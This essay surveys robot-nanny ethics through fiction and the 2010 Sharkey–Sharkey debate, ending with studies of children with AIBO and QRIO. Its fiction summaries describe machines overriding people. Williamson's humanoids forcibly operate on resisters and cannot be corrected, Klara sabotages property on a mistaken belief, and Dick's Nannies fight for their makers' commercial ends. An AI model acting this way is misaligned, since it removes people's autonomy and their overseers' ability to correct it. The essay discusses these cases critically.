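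George finally arranges a tour of the robot factory, where he has had Robbie put to work. Gloria sees Robbie and runs across the floor into the path of a tractor. Robbie saves her when the adults cannot reach her in time, and Grace gives in. The rescue addresses Grace's fear that the robot might be dangerous, but not her better argument, since Gloria still has no friends her own age and was in front of the tractor only because she was running to Robbie.

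### Loyal machines and the firms that sell them

Asimov's "Robbie" ends with the heroine of his later stories recalling that talking robots had made the silent models obsolete by 2002. Philip K. Dick made that kind of obsolescence the basis of his story "Nanny". He wrote it in August 1952, according to the website Philip K. Dick Fans, and the magazine *Startling Stories* published it in 1955.

Every family in the story owns a mechanical Nanny. While one family sleeps, its Nanny goes out to the back yard and fights the neighbours' machine. It needs repairs, and the family is advised to buy a newer model instead. Then, when it takes the children to play in the park, a much larger Nanny attacks and destroys it. The father buys the toughest Nanny on the market, which delights the children. The new Nanny soon wrecks another family's, and that family's father goes out to buy an even bigger one.

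Philip K. Dick Fans notes that the manufacturers are behind the fighting. Torras (2010), in *Robbie, the pioneer robot nanny*, reads the story as a satire of firms that make their competitors' products obsolete and then, as a consequence, their own. A bigger Nanny protects a family only until the neighbours buy one too. After that, each machine is as likely to lose as before, and every household is poorer.

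Dick focuses on the risk created by commercial incentives. M3GAN kills because her maker gave her a badly chosen objective, whereas Dick's Nannies do exactly what their manufacturers want. They look after the children, as the parents paid them to do, but they also serve a second objective that no parent chose. Neither clearer instructions from the family nor closer supervision of the usual kind would remove that objective. Torras points out that Dick's Nanny has a visual report screen, which lets parents follow their children's outdoor games from the living room, much as PaPeRo's cameras later did, but this doesn't help parents monitor what the machine does while everyone is asleep.

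Dick conveys the children's feelings through pronouns, as Torras also noticed. The Nanny is "it" when the narrator describes a scene and "she" when a child is looking. A child who thinks of the machine as "she" will want it mended or replaced, and the manufacturer profits either way. Real companies could benefit from this attachment without staging fights. A child's affection could help sell repairs, a subscription or next year's model, and the parents would find it harder to refuse than if an ordinary appliance had broken.

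### Protection that leaves people nothing to do

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) features robots that look after everybody and treat adults much as a nervous parent treats a toddler. These small, graceful black machines are called humanoids, and their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, a struggling dealer in cruder robots, meets them on his way home. He and his wife, Aurora, have a ten-year-old son and an eleven-year-old daughter whose music lessons they can barely afford.

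The humanoids politely offer every home a free trial with no down payment, and ask the owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid told him he no longer has to work. When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over. It has no wish to punish him, but explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel. It also assures him that humanoids cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

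Under that exception, the humanoids forbid any activity that might endanger the person doing it, and they operate on the brains of people who resist so that these people can live happily under supervision. The surgery satisfies the directive by changing the person to suit the care. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after a terrible war, designing them so that no human could exploit them. As a result, nobody can correct them, including Sledge. He and Underhill try and fail to destroy the central brain that controls the machines. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who comes back contented and remembers nothing of his former life, and Underhill goes home to sit with folded hands.

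Williamson's directive includes the word "obey", but protecting people takes priority over obeying them, as it does under Asimov's laws. Torras observes that a robot following the First Law would have to save people even against their will, which would limit their freedom somewhat. Williamson had already taken this idea to its extreme in 1947, with machines that leave people almost no freedom.

The humanoids' rule is nearly right for a two-year-old, since parents do take away the scissors whatever the child wants. It becomes wrong as the child grows, but the humanoids don't relax it. Football in the road is the kind of game they would stop a boy from playing. Williamson traced the feeling of the story to his infancy on a remote ranch in Mexico, where his mother was terrified of the surroundings and kept him in a crib when he needed to get out and crawl. In a 1991 interview he recalled feeling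 overprotected by people he could not hate, because he loved them.

C. Robert Cargill's novel *Day Zero* (2021) makes the same single-mindedness heroic. Pounce, a nanny robot in the shape of a stuffed tiger, fights to keep eight-year-old Ezra alive when other robots throw off their controls and set out to exterminate humanity. Pounce's objective is close to M3GAN's, but the machines around Ezra really do mean to kill him, and there is no working society to help. Ignoring everything except the child's safety therefore does far less harm than it would in an ordinary school week.

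### A child who responds only to machines

Ted Chiang's "Dacey's Patent Automatic Nanny" (2011) is written as a museum catalogue entry. According to SuperSummary's *Exhalation*, a study guide to the collection that reprints it, the inventor is Reginald Dacey, a Victorian mathematician whose wife dies giving birth to their son Lionel. Dacey discovers that the boy's nanny is cruel, finds fault with her replacements and designs a machine to do the job. The advertisements promise that it cannot steal or expose a child to bad influences. The machine sells 150 units in six months. In 1901, after a child's parents tamper with the springs of one of the machines, it throws the child and kills him, and the public loses interest.

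Lionel grows up determined to prove his father right. He has a machine raise a boy, Edmund, until the age of two, then sends him to an institution when the boy doesn't respond to people. A doctor there finds that Edmund, now five, is not growing properly. Edmund gains height and weight once he has an Automatic Nanny. At thirteen he begins to learn, when the staff teach him using remote-controlled arms and voices altered to sound mechanical. They realise they had misjudged his intelligence because they had no suitable way to communicate with him.

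Edmund's machine never malfunctions, but it harms him by being his only carer. Chiang isolates this developmental harm from the accident the public feared. The harm doesn't require the machine to want the boy to itself or to have a hidden commercial purpose. Lionel sets the limits, and he is using the child to win an argument. Removing the machine doesn't undo the harm, because Edmund does worse without it, as Gloria does without Robbie.

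SuperSummary compares Edmund with children who use screens and tablets from an early age. The comparison is loose, because most of those children also have people looking after them. One question in the 2010 dispute over robot nannies was how far findings about severely neglected children apply to part-time robot care.

### A machine in place of a person

The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is an Artificial Friend, a solar-powered robot that families buy as company for a child. Klara belongs to Josie, a seriously ill girl whose elder sister has already died. Josie's mother asks Klara to study how the girl walks and talks. Klara later learns that if Josie dies, her mother wants the robot to continue as Josie in an artificial body, though Josie believes she is only sitting for a portrait.

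Josie is fond of Klara without being dependent on it. She has a close human friend, and after she recovers she grows up and leaves for college, while Klara spends its last days in a yard. The mother is most at risk of dependence, because she would live with a copy of her daughter if Josie died.

Klara would rather save Josie than replace her. It believes the Sun can heal people, so it sabotages a polluting machine to win the Sun's favour. Josie's father helps without knowing the full reason. Klara's devotion is gentle, but Klara damages other people's property because of a mistaken belief that nobody has had the chance to correct.

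Ishiguro separates the risk of substituting a robot for a person from the risk that the robot performs badly. Klara thinks it could have imitated Josie accurately and still have failed, because what was special about Josie lay in the people who loved her. The same doubt applies to a robot that stands in for a parent, which might copy a father's voice and bedtime routine without having any of his history with the child. A three-year-old might not notice the difference, but that settles the matter only if a child can't lose something important without feeling the loss.

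### What a story can test

Torras, a roboticist and novelist, defends science fiction as a way to bring the public into robot ethics. She argues that robot nannies would help bring up future generations, so specialists should not decide alone what kind to build. She had little success explaining the prospects to lay audiences, but her 2008 novel *The Sentimental Mutation* reached far more people. One of its characters complains that efficient robots spoil their owners by making decisions for them, and another answers that robots can stimulate creativity.

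Fiction can present the reasons on both sides of the debate over robot nannies. Torras admires "Robbie" for setting a mother who distrusts the robot against a father who trusts technology. She also finds that Asimov and Dick raised questions decades before Sharkey and Sharkey did, such as whether a robot should pull a child out of traffic.

Stories are good at exposing assumptions. George Weston assumes that a safe robot must be good for his daughter, and Sledge assumes that a machine nobody can misuse will do no harm. One coherent counterexample shows that such a conclusion doesn't follow automatically. But a fictional counterexample shows only that people can imagine the outcome, not that it could happen in a real home or how often it would.

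Plots are also a biased sample, because a robot that bores its owner and is kept in a cupboard most of the time makes a poor novel, even if that outcome is common in practice. Hindsight adds another bias, because readers remember the predictions that came true. Asimov imagined that robots would be able to run and play years before they could hold a conversation while moving about. Engineers achieved fluent conversation first, and home robots are still slow at fetching and tidying.

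Even Torras sometimes treats a plot invention as a fact about real machines. In Ray Bradbury's "I Sing the Body Electric", a bereaved child accepts an electric grandmother once it has shown that it is immortal. Torras concludes that robot nannies have an advantage over human ones because they do not come and go. But a real robot can be lost when its maker closes, as the owners of Moxie learned.

Three of the five works depend on abilities that no machine has. Robbie understands a child's moods and is fast and gentle enough to snatch her from danger. The humanoids outperform people at everything and share one mind across many planets. Klara is supposed to be able to pass for a particular girl within the girl's own family. Dick's Nannies are also more capable than current household robots, but his point about sellers' incentives would hold for a much simpler product. Chiang's nanny needs no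 intelligence, though nobody sells a machine that can tend a baby alone for two years.

A story's warning can apply to real machines that lack the fictional robot's abilities. Torras recalls that in 1997 many children became attached to the Tamagotchi, a toy they had to feed and nurse when it was ill. Children may therefore become dependent on machines less capable than Robbie. Overprotection on Williamson's scale does require a capable machine, because a machine cannot take away people's freedom unless it is able to stop them.

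No researcher could ethically repeat Lionel Dacey's experiment. Torras quotes Sharkey and Sharkey on this point, and warns against letting companies run such an experiment, uncontrolled, in the homes of incautious customers. Chiang could decide how Edmund turned out, so anyone who wants to know what would happen to a real child has to reason from other evidence.

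## The 2010 dispute over robot nannies

Volume 11, Issue 2 of *Interaction Studies* (2010) opened with Sharkey and Sharkey's *The crying shame of robot nannies*, followed by commentaries, many by roboticists and psychologists. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) answered the commentaries in the same issue with *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*. Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, counts 29 writers in the debate. She traces the public controversy to 2008, when Noel Sharkey asked at a British science festival whether robot childminders might produce "a generation of social misfits".

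The two sides agreed on more than the papers' titles suggest. According to the Sharkeys, every commentator except possibly one pair thought it was a bad idea to leave a child entirely in the care of robots. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone would do this, and about how a few hours a day with a robot would affect a child who is also cared for by parents.

Sharkey and Sharkey accept robots for children as toys and in therapy, teaching and research. They also accept robots that a distant parent operates by remote control, for example to hug a child in hospital. Torras argues similarly in her commentary that a robot may usefully entertain and look after children, much as a television or a security camera does, but that problems begin when companies sell it as an emotional surrogate.

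### The argument in five steps

Sharkey and Sharkey do not number their premises, but their argument runs as follows.

1. Robots will keep children safe and occupied for long enough that parents can leave them.
2. Children will form relationships with these robots.
3. Robots cannot read and answer a child's needs as a sensitive carer does.
4. Long deprivation of sensitive care damages a child's development.
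5. So near-exclusive care by robots risks serious harm.

The conclusion concerns near-exclusive care, which no company was offering. Sharkey and Sharkey say they deliberately chose this extreme case, as engineers load a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. The method is reasonable, but most of the work remains to be done, because a typical family's use would fall somewhere between no robot care and near-exclusive robot care.

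### Keeping a child safe and busy

Parents already use films to keep children occupied, but a child soon gets restless and somebody has to check on her. Sharkey and Sharkey expected robots to let parents stay away longer. A robot that only sent pictures would not be enough, because a busy parent would have to keep watching the screen. Some childcare robots of the time already alerted an adult when a child crossed a preset boundary. The Sharkeys thought later models would follow a child outdoors and guide her home, and might use the kind of sensors that detect running taps and falls in smart homes for frail elderly people. They also foresaw robots that would physically restrain a child.

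They also quoted customer reviews of the Hello Kitty robot. One reviewer, a single mother and executive, wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". She had found the child asleep in the playroom at about one in the morning, still dressed and curled around the robot, and was glad not to hear the child's lonely cries while she worked. Another parent said an older daughter no longer had to babysit her two-year-old brother. The boy who had stopped asking for the park or the zoo called his robot "Kitty Mommy".

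Sharkey and Sharkey warn that they could not authenticate these comments and do not offer them as rigorous evidence. Other parents on the website called the reviewers cold or said they did not deserve children. Even if every review was genuine, comments from a handful of enthusiasts would be weak evidence of how most owners used the robot. The robot could not walk, so it could not have followed a toddler to the stairs.

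In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson doubted that companies would ever sell robots as nannies, arguing that no company wants to be liable for harm to a child. She expected manufacturers to undersell their robots as toys or monitors and print disclaimers on them. Parents would discover for themselves that the robot could hold a child's attention, as they had with television, but an adult would still have to be near enough to handle an emergency.

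Sharkey and Sharkey accepted much of this and changed their forecast. They now thought robot nannies would enter homes by stealth, and compared the disclaimers to a sign they saw in a San Francisco shop saying its marijuana pipes were for tobacco only. They also took up a suggestion by another commentator, Whitby, that parents might start with strict limits on a child's time alone with the robot and relax them under the pressure of long working hours.

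Later events partly support both sides. In 2016 Avatar Mind launched iPal, a child-sized robot for ages three to eight, mainly in China. Jones recounts that its founder called it "perfect" for the few hours between the end of school and the parents' return from work. Noel Sharkey responded, "This is awful". The company later removed a page from its English website about checking on a child by phone while the parents were away, but the Chinese version stayed up until autumn 2017. Jones thinks criticism of this kind led manufacturers to replace the label "childcare robot" with "companion" or "home robot". Bryson was right that companies would avoid the word "nanny", but iPal's founder did not undersell his product, and the company apparently became more careful because of bad publicity.

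Jones also thinks the word "nanny" weakened the Sharkeys' warning because it makes readers picture an android Mary Poppins, which they can dismiss as unrealistic, and distracts them from a more likely problem. Busy parents may come to rely on remote monitoring of infants who are effectively alone, which doesn't require a humanlike robot.

### Friendship, or attachment?

Sharkey and Sharkey based their premise that children will form relationships with robots mainly on studies of AIBO, a robot dog, and QRIO, a small humanoid robot that spent five months in a day-care centre. (The next section describes these studies.) They acknowledged that researchers in this area use "attachment" and "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do.

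Two roboticists, Feil-Seifer and Matarić, objected that the children in their own studies, aged 5 to 15, quickly saw that a robot was less socially intelligent than a person. Movellan, another roboticist, claimed that any child over nine months can gauge a robot's limits within minutes. Sharkey and Sharkey replied that their argument did not depend on children thinking the robot socially competent. People respond to a sock with eyes as if it were alive, and a robot that moves and answers strengthens this tendency. They added that they were mostly concerned with children under five. They also pointed out that Movellan had helped to run the QRIO study, which concluded that toddlers came to treat the robot more as a peer than as a toy.

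A more probing objection came from attachment research. In *Strange Carers*, Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt list what distinguishes an attachment figure from a friend. An attachment figure serves as a secure base and safe haven and shares a history with the child, and the child grieves if she loses this person. She has only a few such figures and experiences each as an individual who cannot simply be replaced.

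Petters and colleagues then imagine a robot as a part-time helper that works with the parent much as a nurse works with a doctor. The parent makes the overall plan, while the robot carries out instructions, uses some discretion and hands back control when something goes wrong. A child might become familiar with this robot, like it and even go to it when upset, if only so that it would call her mother. They find it much less plausible that she would rely deeply on the robot as a secure base or mourn its loss, and think she would probably stay attached to the human carer.

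Petters and colleagues suspect that parents like the Hello Kitty reviewers would seem unavailable to their child whether or not they owned a robot, and that this unavailability would shape the child's character more than any fault in the robot.

The Sharkeys replied that a robot that starts out assisting a mother may take on more of the childcare with each upgrade, as she comes to trust it. They also pointed out that attachment is not an end in itself, since the carer must go on guiding the child as she grows. They did not dispute Petters and colleagues' prediction about part-time helpers, but they denied that the robot would remain one. Neither side had observations of children living with robots that could support or refute the prediction.

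### Four questions about one child

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, September 2026) shows what such observations would have to include. It distinguishes attachment from an "affective social bond", in which one particular partner measurably steadies a person's emotions and body. Such a bond is narrower than a bond in the ordinary sense of lasting affection. The answers to four questions about a person and a robot lead to one of six verdicts.

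Suppose that Mina, an invented four-year-old, has had a talking robot at home for seven months.

**Is there a tie?** A tie must outlast the novelty, which takes at least a few weeks. Mina must also seek out the robot of her own accord, show distress when it is actually taken away, and indicate that it matters to her. She starts most of their conversations, according to the robot's log. She cried when it went away for repair, and she says she loves it. She therefore has what Khan and Blagrove call an affectional tie. If she showed none of these signs, the verdict would be that there is no relationship to classify.

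**Is it a tie to this robot in particular?** A researcher puts a second robot of the same model next to Mina's and records which one she plays with. In a stricter version, the researcher also copies the first robot's memories of Mina into the second. If she still prefers her own, her tie is to that robot and not just to a character that any unit could perform. Biologists cannot run this stricter test on animals because they cannot give one animal another's memories. Mina chooses her own robot, so her tie now qualifies as an affiliative preference. A child's tie to a much-loved teddy bear could also pass both tests so far.

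The stricter version of the test may be too strict for a child. Mina would fail it if she happily accepted the robot in a new body with its memories of her intact, but she might still be heartbroken if the company deleted the character.

Mina wears a wristband that records her heart rate and skin conductance, both of which respond to stress. The researcher compares her readings across several mildly stressful occasions, such as vaccinations and dental check-ups, with her own robot present, with an identical robot present, and with neither. If both robots calm her equally, Khan and Blagrove call the effect non-specific regulation. The tie is an affective social bond only if her own robot has an effect that the identical one does not. Suppose Mina's robot has such an effect.

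**Does she use it for security?** Mina must use the robot as a safe haven and a secure base, not just be calmer near it. To test for a secure base, the researcher could give her a very hard puzzle and see whether she keeps trying longer with her own robot than with the other one or alone. If she met both conditions and had also passed the first two questions, the researcher would conclude that she was attached, whatever her wristband showed. But Mina gives up just as soon with either robot, and when she falls in the garden she runs past her own robot to her father, so her tie remains an affective social bond.

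Khan and Blagrove insist on distinguishing studies that found no sign of something from studies that never tested for it. When they applied the procedure to a sample of published studies, they classified none of the relationships as attachment. No study had shown both that a person preferred one particular robot and that this robot steadied the person physiologically. They found no relationship to classify in the QRIO study, on which the Sharkeys had relied. The robot had been with the toddlers long enough, but the QRIO researchers had not assessed whether the children were distressed to lose it or how much it mattered to them, so the toddlers may have had a tie to it that nobody tested for.

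A study by Nozawa and colleagues, who placed robots in homes for seven days, came closest to showing attachment. Khan and Blagrove report that children touched the robot more during a separation episode, the kind of comfort-seeking that would mark a safe haven. However, the study compared children who had a robot with children who had none, and did not offer a second robot, so the children may have wanted any soft or lively object within reach.

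Stronger evidence will be slow to arrive, because Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against deliberately separating children from a robot for research. They want researchers to wait for breakdowns and other interruptions that happen anyway. The procedure also cannot test Petters and colleagues' prediction, because it compares the child's robot with another robot, not with a parent. To test that prediction, researchers would have to observe whether a frightened child goes to her robot or her father when both are within reach.

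There is therefore good evidence that children play with robots in a friendly way, but weak evidence that they become attached to them. The Sharkeys' conclusion depends only partly on attachment, because the harm they fear comes from lacking a sensitive human carer, which can happen whether or not the child is attached to a robot. A tie to the robot makes this lack more likely, because it keeps the child content and leads the parents to think all is well.

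### Reading what a child needs

A robot can respond promptly to a child without responding appropriately. Sharkey and Sharkey compare a child crying over a lost toy with a child crying because someone has abused her. A robot might classify both faces as sad and tell both children to cheer up. An adult tries to find out the cause, and may guess that tears over a small upset are really about last night's row between the parents. If the guess is wrong, the child's reaction helps the adult correct it.

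They also draw on research into social referencing, a young child's habit of checking a carer's face to decide what is safe. In one experiment, infants crawled towards a toy across a sheet of clear plastic over what looked like a sheer drop. The infants kept going if their mothers smiled and nodded, and backed away if their mothers looked fearful. Engineers could make a robot smile or frown, but the robot would also have to work out what the child was about to do and whether that was sensible for her.

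Ainsworth and her colleagues found that the mothers of insecurely attached infants tended to misjudge their babies' signals, for example by playing with them when they were tired or feeding them when they wanted company. Sharkey and Sharkey expected a robot to make similar mistakes. They concluded that a child left with one would at best become insecurely attached to it and would more probably develop an attachment disorder. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence allows, since they concede later in the same article that nobody can tell without systematic experiments whether even exclusive robot care would cause illness.

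The research on day care applies more directly to a child who has parents. Dettling and colleagues measured cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, in children aged three to five. Those who spent the day with a focused, responsive childminder had levels similar to those of children at home with their mothers. Levels were higher in group care where children got less focused attention. Belsky and colleagues found that teachers reported more problems among children who had spent more time in childcare centres, though children who received better care tended to have larger vocabularies. Sharkey and Sharkey infer that regular part-time robot care might cause some stress and minor behavioural problems. Their inference assumes that an unresponsive robot affects a child as an inattentive adult does. These studies could not test that assumption because all the carers were human.

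Hardly anyone in the debate claimed that robots could match a good carer. Mercer, a developmental psychologist, noted that even depressed mothers often give babies poor emotional feedback, and that their babies may be slower to develop language. She thought a robot was unlikely to do well. Van den Broek, another commentator, thought the technical problems were so great that robot nannies might never exist outside fiction. Sharkey and Sharkey replied that the robots' lack of ability would not stop people from using them as substitutes. They conceded one case to Wallach, who thought a baby rocked to sleep in a robot's soft arms would probably be no worse off than one alone in a crib.

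Sharkey and Sharkey argued that even convincing conversation would not amount to understanding what a particular child needed to hear. The fluency that robots have since gained from language models therefore does not by itself refute the premise.

### Harlow's monkeys and the Romanian orphanages

Sharkey and Sharkey first cite studies of Romanian orphanages as evidence of the damage that deprivation does. Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned young children either to stay in an institution or to move to foster families. Children in the institutions had greatly reduced intellectual performance compared with children who grew up with their original families, though this comparison was not randomized. Chugani and colleagues scanned the brains of Romanian orphans who had received almost no mothering and found less activity than normal in several regions, including the hippocampus and amygdala.

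The orphanage studies show that extreme neglect is harmful, but they didn't involve robots. To find out what an artificial carer might add, Sharkey and Sharkey look to 1950s experiments on monkeys. The American psychologist Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys in isolation with artificial mothers, some made of bare wire and others covered in soft terry cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied their milk. When the cloth mother was in the room, they explored unfamiliar toys and ran back to it for reassurance instead of cowering in a corner.

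The infants used the cloth mother as a secure base and a safe haven, although it never responded to them. But they did not develop normally. They clutched themselves, rocked back and forth and behaved strangely with other monkeys. A young animal can therefore be attached to something that does not give it what it needs. If this holds for children, a child's obvious devotion to a robot would be no evidence that the robot was looking after her well.

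In a later experiment, Mason and Berkson hung the cloth mother from the ceiling so that it swung and the infant monkeys had to work harder to hold it. These monkeys developed more normally. Monkeys that grew up with dogs did better still, although the dogs were not acting as mothers. These results suggest that a robot that moves and responds might do less damage than a cloth dummy, but that a living companion provides something more.

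Belpaeme and Morse, in *Time will tell why it is too early to worry* (2010), thought the alarm was premature. According to the Sharkeys, they argued that robots would be far better at social interaction than Harlow's wire mothers, and that engineers could already build robots that hold a child's interest for a long time. The Sharkeys replied that this was part of the problem, because a robot that holds a child's interest without being an adequate carer will keep the child away for longer from people who are. Their reply is sound if the robot replaces time with people, but weaker if it replaces time alone in a cot.

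We can learn little from the monkeys or the orphans about a child with attentive parents. Harlow's infants had no living mother, and the orphans were without a family day and night, whereas a child who spends the afternoon with a robot may be back with her parents by evening. The studies support the Sharkeys' claim about near-exclusive care, and they also give some support to the opposite conclusion for a child who would otherwise have nobody. The Sharkeys accept that a robot might be better than nothing in such orphanages, but only as a last resort, because they fear underfunded institutions would buy robots when they needed staff.

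### A few hours a day

The two sides held similar views on ordinary use. Sharkey and Sharkey write that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than watching television, provided adults are careful about what they allow the robot to do. They do not know whether the dangers of exclusive robot care lessen gradually as a child gets more human company or disappear once the child has enough.

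Bryson based her objection on the same comparison with television. She argued that parents would see the resemblance and would not mistake robots for sufficient care, so in most respects robots would be no more dangerous than things children already live with. She feared that exaggerating the psychological damage would lead people to ignore the warnings that mattered. She also thought AI companions might help some children in unexpected ways, perhaps by giving them stability or a better understanding of what it means to be human.

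In their reply, Sharkey and Sharkey offered no new evidence that part-time care does harm. Zoll and Spielhagen had objected from the opposite side, arguing that even short periods with a robot would be worse than television, because interaction encourages the child to form a relationship with the robot and could affect how the child attaches to people. They wanted proof that such robots benefit children, not just that they do no harm. The Sharkeys said the risk was worth investigating and called the point about benefit crucial.

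Other commentators tried to identify an age at which robot care would be safe. Movellan saw little danger after 12 months, when a child has formed her main attachments. Ruiz-del-Solar set the age at five and suggested that a robot could keep an older child company, and away from street gangs, when she would otherwise be home alone. Sharkey and Sharkey agreed that age matters but thought the question needed more research. An age limit would not address Bryson's main worry, that some children may come to prefer machines because machines are more predictable than people. She suggested studying people who choose computer opponents over human ones in online games, but warned that even if this preference correlated with introversion, that would not prove the machines were bad for them.

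A robot nanny's effect on a child depends largely on what the robot's time replaces. Bryson thought robots might free an adult's attention for other things, or let one adult manage more children without exhaustion. A father on his own with twins may be calmer at bedtime as a result, but a mother who answers email until her daughter is asleep has fewer of the exchanges on which a child's security depends. Both families would report the same number of hours with the robot, so a study that only counted hours could miss the difference.

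### Is a machine that seems to care lying to the child?

A robot that does a child no psychological harm might still wrong her by appearing to care when it does not. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar charge about robot pets for elderly people in 2002. He argued that owners benefit only if they systematically delude themselves, which breaches a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designing robots to encourage the delusion is unethical. Sharkey and Sharkey thought young children were at least as easy to mislead, but they rejected a blanket rule against such illusions, since puppeteers also make children believe in minds that are not there. An optical illusion on paper is entertainment, but painting the same illusion on a road to make drivers crash is harmful. In their view, a robot's illusion becomes harmful deceit when someone uses it to lure a child into a false relationship,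 or when it leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do.

Lying ordinarily means saying what one believes to be false, so a robot that tells a child it loves her may not be lying. The responsibility lies with people, and Sharkey and Sharkey say that blaming the robot would be like blaming a knife for a murder. If a toy runs on a language model, perhaps nobody wrote that particular sentence, but the company still chose to present the toy as a friend.

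Bryson thought people would largely deceive themselves and that public education could deal with this, although she also accused academic roboticists of being among the leading sources of the deception. Her view is plausible for parents, who can read a disclaimer, but not for a three-year-old. *Time will tell why it is too early to worry* defends the deception of children directly, arguing that carers normally create false beliefs in children. Father Christmas is one example. The Sharkeys' reply does not address this point, but their article suggests an answer, because they judge an illusion by its purpose and effects. The story of Father Christmas requires little of a child, and the parents who tell it are there to comfort her when she stops believing it.

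Many children half know that a robot is a machine. The same half-knowledge about a doll does no harm, since a child who says her doll is ill will also say, if asked, that she is playing. Knowing that a robot is a machine seems to influence children's behaviour less. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which 60 children aged 5 to 13 met Cog and Kismet, two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Kismet failed to speak to them, the children said it was deaf, shy or asleep. Showing them how the robots worked did not seem to change their view. Telling children the truth is still worthwhile, but it may not stop them from treating the robot as a friend.

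Half knowing makes the deception less serious, since a child who can say "it's only a robot" has not been wholly fooled, but it does not protect her from dependence. Khan and Blagrove argue that disclosure can correct a false belief about a robot's inner life, but that people who rely on a robot to stay calm will suffer when it goes, whatever they believe about it. Mina could explain to her father that her robot has no feelings and still be unable to sleep while it is away for repair.

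## What children did with robots in four studies

Much of the 2010 dispute concerned how children behave around robots, and by then researchers had been filming such encounters for almost a decade. In three of the best-known studies, researchers observed children with the robot dog AIBO in 2001 and 2002, the small humanoid QRIO in 2005, and a larger humanoid, Robovie, in 2007. None of these robots could hold an open-ended conversation on its own. In the fourth study, published in March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers observed children with Gabbo, a commercially available soft toy that runs on a language model. In all four studies, the robot was a playmate, and adults looked after the children.

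### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues compared how 80 children treated AIBO, then the most advanced robot pet on sale, and a plush dog of about the same size. Half of the children were 34 to 50 months old, and half were 58 to 74 months old. The researchers published a short report in 2004 and the full article in 2006.

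Each child had one session of about 45 minutes, split between the two dogs, and the researchers varied which dog came first. The child played freely for two or three minutes, then kept playing while an interviewer asked questions. Some children answered questions about the dog's body and mind, such as whether AIBO would eat a dog biscuit or could feel happy. Others answered questions about friendship and morality, such as whether it was OK that the interviewer had hit AIBO or OK to leave it alone for a week. The interviewer asked all the children whether each dog was alive and could die.

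The children's answers hardly differed between the two dogs. On average, 66% credited AIBO with mental states and 64% did so for the stuffed dog. The figures for moral standing, meaning that how people treat the dog matters for the dog's own sake, were 63% and 67%. About a quarter of the children treated AIBO as alive, and a fifth treated the stuffed dog that way.

The videos showed much larger differences. Kahn and colleagues coded 2,360 behaviours and sorted them into six categories.

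| Behaviour | AIBO | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get a response, such as offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Affection | 294 | 310 |
| Exploring the dog | 221 | 150 |
| Startling or drawing back | 143 | 1 |
| Mistreatment | 39 | 184 |
| Making the dog move or speak | 20 | 207 |

The counts in the table add up to 2,432, slightly more than the stated total. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the comparison. Their statistical test compared how each child treated one dog with how the same child treated the other, so a few unusually rough children could not have produced the gap in mistreatment by themselves.

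Slightly fewer children granted moral standing to AIBO than to the stuffed dog they were throwing about, so their answers don't support the idea that they thought AIBO could be hurt. They may have been gentler with AIBO because it was hard and moved without warning, and a child who is a little afraid of a robot is unlikely to thump it on the floor. Children also tend to squash plush dogs, which the researchers counted as rough handling. There is stronger evidence that the children expected AIBO to respond. They offered it things and gave it orders, whereas they had to supply the stuffed dog's movements and voice themselves.

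Kahn and colleagues suspected that children do not class a robot like AIBO as simply living or lifeless. They said that asking whether AIBO is alive is like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. They also supposed that a robot could hold back a child's social and moral development if it partly replaced living companions while copying only some of what they do. A single play session could not test this.

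### QRIO in the toddlers' classroom

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, studied children with a robot for much longer. People usually lost interest in commercial robots after less than ten hours in total, and the researchers wanted to know whether a better robot could hold their interest for longer. Between March and July 2005 they brought QRIO, a walking humanoid 58 centimetres tall, into a classroom at the University of California, San Diego, for 45 sessions averaging 50 minutes. The class had about 12 children, who could leave for another room or the playground whenever they liked. The article gives their ages as 18 to 24 months in one place and 10 to 24 months in another. Tanaka's laboratory at the University of Tsukuba uses the wider range.

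QRIO ran mostly on its own software, but about every two minutes Tanaka sent it a short command suggesting a direction to walk or look, or an action such as dancing, sitting down or giggling. QRIO could override these commands but seldom did. According to the researchers, the commands did little more than keep the robot near the middle of the room, prevent collisions and vary its behaviour when it was idle.

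For the first 27 sessions QRIO used its full range of behaviour. At first it did not seem responsive, because toddlers had gone by the time it waved at them. From session 11 it giggled as soon as a child touched its head, which often started a round of play. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, and in six of these it danced to the same song 20 times in a row. They restored its full range for the last three sessions. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched 15 sessions on video and turned a dial to rate the quality of the interaction. Their ratings rose steadily over the first phase, fell sharply when the robot became repetitive, and recovered at the end.

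Tanaka recorded from the videos whether children touched the robot's arms or hands, legs or feet, trunk, head or face. A second coder largely agreed with him. The researchers also recorded where toddlers deliberately touched one another during the last two sessions, and calculated how closely the touches on the robot in each session correlated with this pattern. A correlation of 1 would mean that touches on the robot rose and fell across the body exactly as they did between toddlers, and 0 would mean no such relation. The correlation rose from about 0 in the first session to almost 1 in the last, which is the main evidence for the claim that the children came to treat QRIO "as a peer rather than as a toy".

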